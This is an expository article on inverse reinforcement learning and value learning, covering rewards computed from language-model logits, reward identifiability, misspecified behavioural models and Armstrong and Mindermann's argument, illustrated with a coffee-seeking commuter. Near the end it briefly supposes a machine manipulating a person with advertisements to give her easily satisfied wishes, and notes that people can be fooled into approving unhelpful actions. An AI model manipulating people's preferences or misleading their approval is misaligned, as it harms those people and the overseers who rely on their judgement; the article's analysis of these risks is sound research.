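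*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes the hidden reward as a reward for the data's logical consistency. The derivation doesn't support that description, because a model trained on fallacious arguments would satisfy the same equations and its reward would favour fallacies.

### Frequency read as value

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, A's reward is higher than B's by

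ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Researchers usually convert such a gap into a preference with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which people choose the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). For a gap of 1.39, this is 80%. So if writers produce A four times as often as B, this calculation treats frequency as a measure of value and implies that people prefer A four times out of five.

This is the right reading if writers choose answers because they are good and choose worse ones only by mistake. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, lists near-optimal training data among the assumptions behind the result. Much of the text on the internet doesn't meet this standard. A common misconception may appear more often than its correction, and a model that predicts text accurately would then give the misconception a higher reward.

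The temperature is also an assumption, because the frequencies alone don't determine it. At a temperature of 0.5, the same probabilities imply a reward gap of 0.69 and a preference of 67%. At 2, they imply a gap of 2.77 and a preference of 94%.

Another difficulty is that people can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose that 80% of writers recommend coffee, in ten equally common phrasings, and 20% recommend tea, always in the same words. Each coffee answer then has a probability of 0.08 and a lower reward than the tea answer, and the formula implies that only 29% of people would prefer it to the tea answer.

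### One policy, many rewards

Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it changes the rewards. Suppose a model begins an answer with "coffee" or "tea", with logits of ln 4 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After either word, it outputs "please" or "now", each with a logit of 0. The table shows the rewards before and after adding 3 to both logits in the state that follows "coffee".

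| | "coffee" | "tea" | "please" after "coffee" | "coffee please" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 added after "coffee" | −2.31 | −0.69 | 3 | 0.69 |

The model writes exactly the same texts as before, but "coffee" has gone from the better first word to the worse one. This is a case of potential shaping, and it means that the reward for a single token is partly arbitrary. Next-token training doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. The total reward for a complete answer is more reliable. Adding a constant to the logits at the prompt would raise the total for every answer to that prompt equally, so it wouldn't change how those answers compare.

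Engineers nevertheless want rewards for parts of an answer, for example to find the step where a proof goes wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes a related mismatch in models that are trained on labels for whole answers, which constrain only the total reward, and then used to score unfinished answers.

### What the theorems promise

Li, Xu and colleagues accept that behaviour cannot reveal the true reward itself, so their first theorem concerns preferences between pairs of answers. It assumes that the writer is Boltzmann-rational, in the sense that the writer's policy is the best one for the true reward plus the entropy bonus. For answers of T tokens, the preferences computed from the model then differ from the true ones by at most

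(α·T/2)·ε

where ε is the largest difference, for any token in any context, between the log-probabilities of the writer and the model. The bound is weak for long answers. With a temperature of 1, 100 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the computed preference could be wrong by 50 percentage points. If the model gives even one token half its true probability in some unusual context, ε is at least 0.69, and the bound is useless for answers of three tokens or more.

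The second theorem compares the imitator with a new policy trained on the reward by reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the bound on the imitator's loss of true reward grows with T²·ε, the familiar rate for compounding error, while the bound on the new policy's loss grows only with T·ε. They present this as a proof that reinforcement learning corrects the imitator's compounding mistakes.

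This overstates the result, because both bounds are upper limits. The first allows the imitator to do badly but doesn't show that it does, and Foster and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions the loss from cloning need not grow with length. The new policy's advantage also has a simpler explanation. Because its training includes no entropy bonus, it always gives the answer with the highest reward, which is the most likely one. In the example with answers A and B, a writer who chooses A 80% of the time earns an average log-probability of −0.50, whereas a policy that always chooses A earns −0.22. A perfect imitator would also earn −0.50, so the policy beats it even though it has no mistakes to correct. The gain comes from treating every B as an error. If writers chose B when the circumstances called for it, and the prompt didn't mention those circumstances, always choosing A would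 make the answers worse.

Li, Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for the reward computed from it. They also keep the model that supplies the reward fixed during training. If the reward instead rises with the current confidence of the model being trained, training makes that model's most likely answers even more likely, which raises their reward again. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes this feedback as unavoidable for such methods.

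### How well the reward judges answers

Li, Xu and colleagues ran their main test on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers to questions about chat, maths, code and safety. They computed rewards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted how often the better answer scored higher. They compared this method with asking the same model whether each answer was good, and with using *reward models*, which are networks trained specifically to score answers, usually from people's choices between pairs.

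*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) later put the same reward through a harder test. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, and each prompt describes a need that only one answer fits. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, so guessing would score 50.

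| How the answers were scored | RM-Bench | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward computed from Qwen's logits | 70.2 | 61.3 |
| Asking Qwen whether the answer is good | 64.6 | 66.8 |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 70.1 | 70.0 |

On RM-Bench, the computed reward matched the best trained model overall. It scored 84.7 in chat, where no trained model scored above 71.2, but its scores of 56.7 in maths and 53.2 in code were behind the best trained models. On the hardest comparisons it scored 49.4, no better than chance, while asking the same model to judge the answers gave 57.8. Asking was also better overall on RMGAP. A model can evidently identify a good answer even when it is unlikely to write that answer itself.

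The benchmark tests also departed from the theory in two ways. The model had been tuned to follow instructions, so its logits were not shaped by next-token prediction alone. Li, Xu and colleagues also gave later tokens less weight instead of adding up the token rewards equally. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 3%, reached at about the fiftieth token. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary constants affect the total. If the second word of "coffee please" counts for 95%, adding 3 to the later logits lowers the total from 0.69 to 0.54 without changing the model's behaviour.

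Instructions can change the reward, which is useful for serving different people. With a prompt describing academic preferences, the computed reward picked the preferred answer in 77% of academic comparisons and 53% of entertainment comparisons. With a prompt about entertainment, it did so in 30% of academic comparisons and 72% of entertainment comparisons. A value learner therefore needs somebody to describe whose preferences the reward should reflect.

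Reinforcement learning on the computed reward also raised a maths model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example Li, Xu and colleagues give, the original model drifted into writing Python code and failed to solve the problem, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. Training could have produced this gain by making likely continuations likelier, whether or not those continuations reflect what anyone values.

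### Rewards recovered from fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply the same equivalence to *fine-tuning*, the further training of a language model on example answers. They started with four base models that had not been tuned to follow instructions and trained them on 100,000 examples, many of them written by other language models. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

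r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The subtraction addresses a problem with length. The log of a probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a model trained on log-probabilities alone learns to stop early.

GPT-4o compared the resulting models with the fine-tuned ones they had started from. The new models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. When Li, Vu and colleagues used the log-probability alone as the reward, the models won less than half of comparisons in eleven of twelve tests, and only 40% in the worst. Models trained with a version of the reward that kept the state values won between 52% and 64%, although in theory that version should favour the same policy as log-probability alone. The paper doesn't make clear whether this version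 also used the halfway copy, which might explain the difference.

The method can also locate a mistake. In a question about overtime pay, the researchers changed a correct answer so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

These results are useful, but the successful reward now measures what became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning, rather than how often the demonstrators wrote something. Differences in log probability can mislead when both probabilities are tiny. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found this problem when it used the difference between two companies' base models as a reward. A token whose probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million gains 4.6, while one that rises from 20% to 80% gains only 1.39. The study therefore weighted each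 difference by the token's average probability under the two models.

Log-probability alone did better in experiments on writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, used it to train a fine-tuned Qwen model further, and eight of nine writing scores rose. They divided the reward by the length of the text, which removes the incentive to stop early, and included a good reference text in each comparison during training. The reward still pushed the model towards stock phrases, and they prove that, for a single word, always choosing the most likely one maximises the reward. When they gave extra reward to words that fine-tuning had made more likely, especially those that were still not the obvious choice, all nine scores rose.

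### A stability theorem that does not hold

Li, Vu and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the recovered reward is at least as reliable as the policy. They bring back a penalty on rewards, ψ(r), and define the recovered reward for a policy π as the one that best separates the demonstrator from π after subtracting the penalty. At that reward,

∇ψ(r̂) = ρ_E − ρ_π

where ∇ψ is the slope of the penalty, and ρ_E and ρ_π record how often the demonstrator and the policy take each action in each state. The proof assumes that at the solution of the IRL problem the policy matches the demonstrator exactly. The right-hand side is then zero, so the true reward r* satisfies ∇ψ(r*) = 0.

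But nothing in this equation depends on the demonstrator. It defines the true reward as the one with the smallest penalty, so the engineers determined the answer when they chose the penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the squared rewards, the "true" reward is zero everywhere. A reward of zero predicts random behaviour, so it can't explain a writer who picks A 80% of the time.

The mistake is to assume that the policy matches the expert exactly. Penalising rewards also makes the policy more random, and in Garg and colleagues' analysis the solution balances closeness to the expert against entropy. If the writer chooses between A and B and the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, the resulting policy picks A about 60% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.4 instead of 1.39.

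A corrected theorem would compare π with the policy of the penalised problem's solution instead of the demonstrator's policy. It would show that the recovered reward is close to that solution, but not that it is close to what the demonstrator wanted. It would also not apply to the reward in the experiments, because the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without the penalty. The win rates are unaffected because they don't depend on the theorem.

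### New wording and new subjects

Developers can also teach a language model a reward directly from people's preferences, and they have two main ways to do it. An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer, the reward head, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. Its score is

r(answer) = β·log [π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt)]

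where π_ref is the model before training and β here is just a scaling constant. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on preferences, produces a reward of this kind.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models on the same pairs of answers. In a small experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

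This happens because the probabilities of all tokens in a given context sum to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "sure". A reward head instead scores the internal representation, which is similar for the two words, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove a simple version of this for one-token answers, assuming that training leaves the internal representations unchanged. In that setting, an implicit model can do no better than chance on words it has not seen, while an explicit one can succeed.

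They then trained both kinds on general chat data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and on maths data. The table shows the proportion of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 0.97 | 0.97 |
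| Maths | Maths with different wording | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Models with a reward head do better than implicit models when the wording changes, but no better, and sometimes worse, when the subject changes. Implicit models trained on chat transferred better to maths and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why. After training on maths, both kinds of model scored close to chance on other subjects, so the evidence that implicit models can transfer better comes only from the models trained on chat.

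The experiments also show that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which rules out the need to learn both as the reason they do worse. On a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time but could not produce any.

All these models learned from preferences, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues derive their rewards from demonstrations. An ordinary language model was trained on many phrasings of the same idea, so it may be less sensitive to wording. But it also divides probability among tokens, as the ten ways of recommending coffee illustrate, and its reward comes from the same log-probabilities. In Zhou and Li's test, a reward head on a Llama model ranked 63% of pairs correctly, and a DPO model with the same base ranked 55% correctly.

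### Planning with the computed reward

The reward was meant to let a planner find the commuter a coffee when her café was closed. Suppose an imitator has learned from her walks to turn left at the corner with a probability of 0.98, and the new scaffolding hardly affects its output. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives turning left a long-run value 3.9 higher than turning right, since ln(0.98/0.02) is 3.9. Adding constants to the logits doesn't change this difference. A policy trained to maximise the computed reward therefore turns left into the scaffolding every time, while the imitator turns right, towards the bakery, 2% of the time.

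Knowing the new street map would help a planner only if the reward didn't depend on the old map. Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards they recover depend on how the environment works, so engineers can't simply reuse them elsewhere. They also describe a variant whose reward depends only on the state, an approach earlier researchers had proposed for making rewards transferable. Under such a reward, the commuter might be rewarded for having a coffee but not for turning left. Reading the reward off an imitator's logits does not separate it from the environment in this way.

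A language model trained on many accounts of closed cafés might give "try the bakery" a high probability. A reward computed from the model would then favour the bakery, but only because the model had already predicted that people go there.

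## What behaviour cannot settle, with or without a goal variable

The arbitrary constants in an imitator's logits are one case of a general problem. Even if an observer knew exactly how often the commuter takes each action in each state, many reward functions would explain her behaviour equally well, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*. How much this matters depends on where a machine uses the reward and whether the observer's behavioural model is right.

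### Moving reward from one step to another

An example adapted from Skalse and Abate has three states: home, the café and work. The commuter gets a reward of 2 for arriving at work and 1 for getting coffee on the way, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight to work is worth 2 and going by the café is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so she goes by the café.

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and changes the reward for each step to

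R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the café has a potential of 10 and the other two states have 0, the reward for the step to the café rises by 9 and the reward for the step from the café to work falls by 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the gain.

| Potential of the café | Home to café | Café to work | Home straight to work | Café route at γ = 0.9 | Café route at γ = 0.89 |
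|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true reward) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10 | −8 | 2 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| −100 | −89 | 102 | 2 | 2.80 | 1.78 |

In the second row she loves reaching the café and hates leaving it. In the third she hates going there but feels enormous relief on getting to work. At a discount factor of 0.9, all three rewards lead to the same behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy, assuming that the agent also gets credit for acting randomly. For each way of assigning a number v(s) to the states, exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v the soft values:

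r(s, a) = α·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In a town with 10 places and 4 actions at each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy fixes only 30 of them, because the four probabilities at each place must sum to 1. That leaves 10 free, one for each place.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is α·log π, and an agent with this reward would behave the same way even if it considered only its next action. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

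### What the usual behavioural models leave open

Skalse and Abate work out which rewards remain possible under the three behavioural models that IRL researchers use most. The simplest model assumes the person always takes a best action. The observer then learns which actions are best, but not by how much. The commuter's walks fit values of 7 for the café, 4 for the bakery and 0 for going without coffee, but they also fit 7, −50 and 6.9. If the café closed, a planner would go to the bakery under the first set of values and go without coffee under the second.

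The other two models allow mistakes. One assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the other assumes she maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the soft Q-function. Under both, the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. Only potential shaping and *S′-redistribution* can still change the reward without changing her behaviour. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If the café has a long queue on half of all mornings, a reward of 0 for meeting the long queue and 4 for the short one has the same average as 2 for each. An outcome that never happens can have any reward. If the café has always been open, a reward of 1,000 for arriving at a closed café fits the data as well as a reward of −1 does.

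In the environment where the observer learned the reward, neither freedom changes the ranking of all possible policies, so a planner using any of the remaining rewards would choose as it would with the true one. Under the model of perfect choice, the planner still finds the best policies, but the ranking of the others may be wrong. That could matter if a machine cannot carry out the best policy and must use another.

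### When the environment changes

A reward of 1,000 for arriving at a closed café stops being harmless on the morning the scaffolding goes up, because a planner that knows about the scaffolding will head for the café. Potential shaping can also cause problems if the observer attaches rewards to actions instead of to the places they lead to. In the second row of the table, setting out for the café earns 10. If the street is blocked and the commuter ends up back at home, a planner using that reward would set out again and again, collecting 10 each time.

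Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a slippery grid. A step to the right lands it directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 3 for landing directly right, −3 for landing directly left and 0 for anything else. Another gives −3 for landing directly right and 3 for each of the diagonals on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down, so the agent's behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. On a grid where steps don't slip, the agent would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

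They also prove a general result about the distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the set of rewards that fit the old behaviour has a diameter of 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that actions affect what happens. The last column of the table gives an example with a tiny change in the discount factor. At 0.89, the third reward makes the café route worth 1.78, less than the 2 for walking straight to work, although the commuter still prefers the café.

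This is a worst case, and a person is unlikely to feel a loss of 89 on walking to a café. An algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards would choose the first row. Skalse and Abate sketch how such a bias could help: if the true reward is probably simple too, only the ambiguity among simple rewards matters. Learned rewards may therefore transfer better in practice than the theorem suggests. But that improvement would come from the observer's prior, since the behaviour fits all three rows.

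### Watching the same person in several environments

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued that people change how they make decisions when government policy changes, so a model of their old decisions stops working when a policymaker needs it to predict the effects of a new policy. The remedy is to find out what people are trying to achieve, and observing them under more than one set of conditions helps.

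Suppose the commuter has a neighbour with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.89. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, all three rewards in the table predict that the commuter goes by the café on 69% of mornings. For the neighbour, they predict 69%, 71% and 45%. Watching the neighbour for a few months would be enough to reject the third reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of observations can be enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant added to every step. The discount factors or transition probabilities have to differ in a way that separates immediate rewards from the value of future states. This requires a reasonable variety of actions, and the three-state example has too few. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping one reward with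 different potentials in the two environments produces the same new reward in both.

An observer who can place an agent in any environment may not need many environments to learn its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for which the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision to which the reward is learned. Doubling the number of states therefore adds a constant number of environments.

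In practice, similar environments provide little information. Distinguishing the first reward in the table from the second requires telling 69% from 71%, which would take about 2,000 mornings. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are this poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward. An observer also can't close cafés at will, and has to assume that the commuter and her neighbour have the same tastes.

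### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on where someone is, not on what she does there. Observers can partly check this assumption, because many policies do not fit any reward of this kind.

The assumption isn't always enough. Suppose the commuter spends every morning in one of several cafés and every afternoon in one of several parks. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every café and subtracting 10 from that of every park changes none of her choices. The observer can rank the cafés and rank the parks, but can't tell whether she likes cafés more than parks. Two states are linked if she can reach either in one step from the same place. Cao and colleagues show that when every action has only one possible result, behaviour determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains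 of these links connect all the states. Here no link connects a café to a park, because she never chooses between them.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) was an early attempt to apply this idea. Its method was meant to learn *disentangled* rewards, which lead to the right behaviour even when the dynamics change. In such adversarial methods, a discriminator network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Its output is the learner's reward, so the learner improves by becoming harder to tell apart from the demonstrator. On tasks that did not require transfer, the method performed about as well as GAIL, an imitation method that does not recover a reward.

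Later work has focused on when such rewards transfer. Cao and colleagues found that the original conditions left unclear which actions the agent needs to have, and were insufficient on some readings. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another condition for discount factors close to 1, based on the rank of the transition probability matrix. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also looks for rewards that work under different dynamics, and notes that the adversarial method assumes the true reward depends only on the state. But people often care about what they do as well as where they end up, so a state-only reward can easily misrepresent the preferences of someone who hates climbing stairs but likes the view from the top.

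### When the behavioural model is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward misleads a planner. Some errors are harmless. If the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1, every inferred reward is twice the true one, and the ranking of policies stays the same. An observer who wants only the best policy can tolerate more error, because it is enough for the commuter's most frequent action in each state to be the best one. An observer who assumes perfect choice cannot tolerate any error in the model.

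None of the three models tolerates an error about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions. However small the error is, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, on the scale where 1 is the maximum. This is also a worst-case result, but it is a worrying one because, as Skalse and Abate observe, researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. (They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. That proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, so it is less of a practical concern.)

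The standard models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests that people give extra weight to the present. An observer who assumes constant discounting can badly misjudge what a procrastinator wants, even if the procrastinator's reward function is not unusual.

Suppose the commuter has ten days to fill in a form for a cheaper season ticket. The effort of filling it in is worth −5 to her, and the ticket will be worth 12 to her later. She gives anything that happens after today half its normal weight. Filling in the form today is worth −5 + 6 = 1, while leaving it until tomorrow looks worth half of 12 − 5, or 3.5. She puts it off for nine days, then fills it in on the tenth because she can't delay any longer.

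One observer assumes that she does not discount and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the ticket is worth 12 to her, or it is worth only 2, which is less than the effort. If the ticket were worth 12, filling in the form today would be no better than filling it in tomorrow, so she would wait on half of the days. If it were worth 2, she would wait on 95% of them. After nine days of waiting, the odds are about 330 to 1 that the ticket is worth only 2 to her. Even after she fills in the form, they are 16 to 1. An observer that knew about her bias would put the odds at 24 to 1, from the same ten days, that the ticket is worth 12 to her.

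The first observer's predictions might not reveal the mistake. Anyone convinced she doesn't care would predict every day that she will leave the form alone, and be right nine times out of ten. But a machine that acted on this belief might throw the form away on the ninth day.

More accurate behavioural models help. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. But psychologists have documented too many biases for anyone to write them all into a model by hand. It would be convenient if a machine could learn the behavioural model and the reward together, from behaviour alone.

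### A coffee lover and a coffee hater with the same habits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person's preferences are. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, meaning whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is π = p(R). To give the observer every advantage, they assume that it already knows π for every possible situation.

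π rules out no reward function. For any R, there is some planner that turns R into π, even if it is only the one that ignores R and always produces π. The observer therefore needs another reason to prefer one pair of planner and reward function to another. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann make simplicity precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

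Preferring simpler pairs does not identify the right one. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first three pairs in the table are absurd, yet each can be built from π with a few extra lines of code.

| How the commuter turns wishes into actions | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Follows her routine whatever she wants | Nothing |
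| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to do what she does |
| Plans fairly well, with ordinary human lapses | Coffee and short walks |
| The reverse of the row above, so she fairly reliably defeats her own wishes | No coffee and long walks |

All five pairs produce the same walks to the café. The problem is sharpest for the last two. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. A perfectly rational person who loves coffee and a perfectly anti-rational one who hates it would both order coffee every morning. The program for the second needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so its complexity is about the same.

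The final step compares the fourth row with the first three. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person's lapses is complicated. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a lapse, and even one person may judge differently on different occasions. The realistic pair therefore seems to contain information that π does not, which would make it more complex than the absurd pairs. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd pairs.

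More observations don't help, because the argument already grants the observer complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. Cao and colleagues could learn from a second environment because they took the behavioural model as given, which this argument does not. If a smoker would go on smoking in every possible environment, observing him still wouldn't show whether he values smoking or has an addiction he wants to be rid of.

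### How strong the argument is

The first steps are straightforward mathematics. The claim about simplicity is weaker, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as negation have short programs, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also present the final step as a conjecture.

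Pairs of "about the same complexity" can still differ enough for the observer to prefer one. Suppose the minus signs add ten bits, and the observer halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. It would prefer the coffee lover to the coffee hater by about 1,000 to 1. But measuring complexity in another language could reverse this advantage, and the advantage doesn't help against the first three rows if the realistic pair is hundreds of bits longer than they are.

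Changing the measure of simplicity does not help the observer either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs remain simple when the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the interpretation in which the commuter wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the one in which she wants to do exactly what she does.

Asking people what they want does not settle the matter by itself, because speech is behaviour too. The policy π already includes everything the commuter would say, and the coffee hater who defeats her own wishes would say that she loves coffee. Her words help only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is sensible but inexact, since people describe their values differently when an interviewer changes only the order of the questions.

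Looking inside a person's head would provide information that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls instead of folding in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, and call because his confident manner suggests that he will win and enjoy it. She calls in both cases, but the algorithm for estimating the odds from the cards is different from the one for reading Bob's face. Even with access to the algorithm, an observer would have to know what each part of it represents, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

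Armstrong and Mindermann favour accepting that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. People evidently share some of these, because the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, yet they often agree about each other's desires and mistakes. Even the weak assumption that people tend to get what they want more often than chance would allow rules out the coffee hater. It does not rule out the commuter who wants to do exactly what she does, since she gets what she wants every time. Excluding her takes a further assumption, perhaps that people want a fairly small number of things and sometimes fail to get them.

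One approach starts with a nearly Boltzmann-rational model of how a person plans, then adapts it to their systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as promising, although Skalse and Abate report that its developers found serious practical difficulties. It seems the right kind of compromise, because it starts from an assumption that could not have come from the data and then uses the data to correct it.

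The choice of assumptions matters even more once the machine can influence the person. Suppose it shows the commuter manipulative advertisements until she buys a certain coffee every day. Her behaviour fits both the hypothesis that she now wants this coffee and the hypothesis that the advertisements have overridden what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine uncertain between the two could calculate that it would do better by giving her wishes that are easy to satisfy.

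### Where each observer makes its assumption

An inverse planner needs a behavioural model, so its programmer has to write one down. Other people can then criticise the discount factor, the value of β, the map and the limits on planning. For example, when assuming Boltzmann noise turned out to produce wrong inferences about agents that backtrack, SIPS replaced that part of the model. Behaviour alone could not have shown that the replacement identified what the agents wanted, but everyone could see what it assumed.

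A direct predictor needs no such assumption. All five commuters in the table walk to the café on the same mornings, so a predictor can forecast her behaviour perfectly without choosing between them. The choice arises only when somebody wants to know her goal. An engineer who computes a reward as α·log π assumes that she does things more often when they are better for her. The resulting reward comes close to describing the commuter who wants to do exactly what she does. A researcher who labels her "desires" by the places she visits assumes that she goes where she wants to go. These assumptions are just as strong as an inverse planner's, but they are easier to overlook because they enter after training, in a formula or a set of labels.

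Researchers would still face the choice even if they found a goal variable inside the predictor and could set it. Raising a variable for how much she likes coffee could make the predictor forecast more trips to the café, and so could raising one for how strong her habit is. To decide which of the two they have found, the researchers need their own view of when she is getting what she wants and when she is making a mistake.

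## What value learning needs, and how far it can go without inferred rewards

To fetch the commuter a coffee, a machine only has to act well in the situations it will meet, which is often much easier than working out what she would want in every possible situation. AI safety researchers call this easier aim *narrow value learning*, which means producing the behaviour someone wants in a limited range of situations. Any method counts, including behaviour cloning, so a narrow value learner may contain no representation of preferences. *Ambitious value learning* is the attempt to find the standards people use to judge whether situations are good, in a form that a machine could apply anywhere.

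Narrow value learning comes in degrees. A system that picks someone's lunch covers very little, and one that helps with her career covers far more. A system that did what she wanted in every possible situation would have to meet all the demands of ambitious value learning. Only systems near that end of the scale have to handle situations that nobody has faced, such as a city deciding how to share out a drug that doubles the human lifespan. People may not have formed any standards for such situations yet, so the machine may have nothing to learn from their past behaviour.

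### Four things a value learner has to do

To help people in new situations, a machine has to predict what they will do, rank options they have never faced, act better than they would, and recognise when it should ask them.

Direct predictors can predict behaviour very well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) modelled people building houses from blueprints in a simplified version of Minecraft. Its best cloned model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of 15%, compared with 0.1% for a model that planned nearly optimally from the same blueprints.

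An engineer can rank options that a person has never faced by describing them to a predictor and seeing which one it predicts the person would choose. This needs no goal variable, and it can work when the new options resemble old ones. But it ranks options by what the person would choose, even when that choice is a mistake. On each of the nine days when the commuter put off her season-ticket form, a perfect predictor would have ranked waiting above filling it in.

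Acting better than people is harder, because a cloned policy contains no measure of better or worse. An engineer can make it always take the most probable action, which removes occasional slips but keeps habitual mistakes. A more powerful method is to predict people's verdicts instead of their actions, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. A planner can then search for the actions with the best predicted verdicts. But those predictions serve as a reward function, so this method still relies on one. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that people are sometimes fooled into approving of unhelpful actions. Inferring a reward from behaviour can also lead to better performance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a method by Syed and Schapire that may find a policy better than the demonstrator's.

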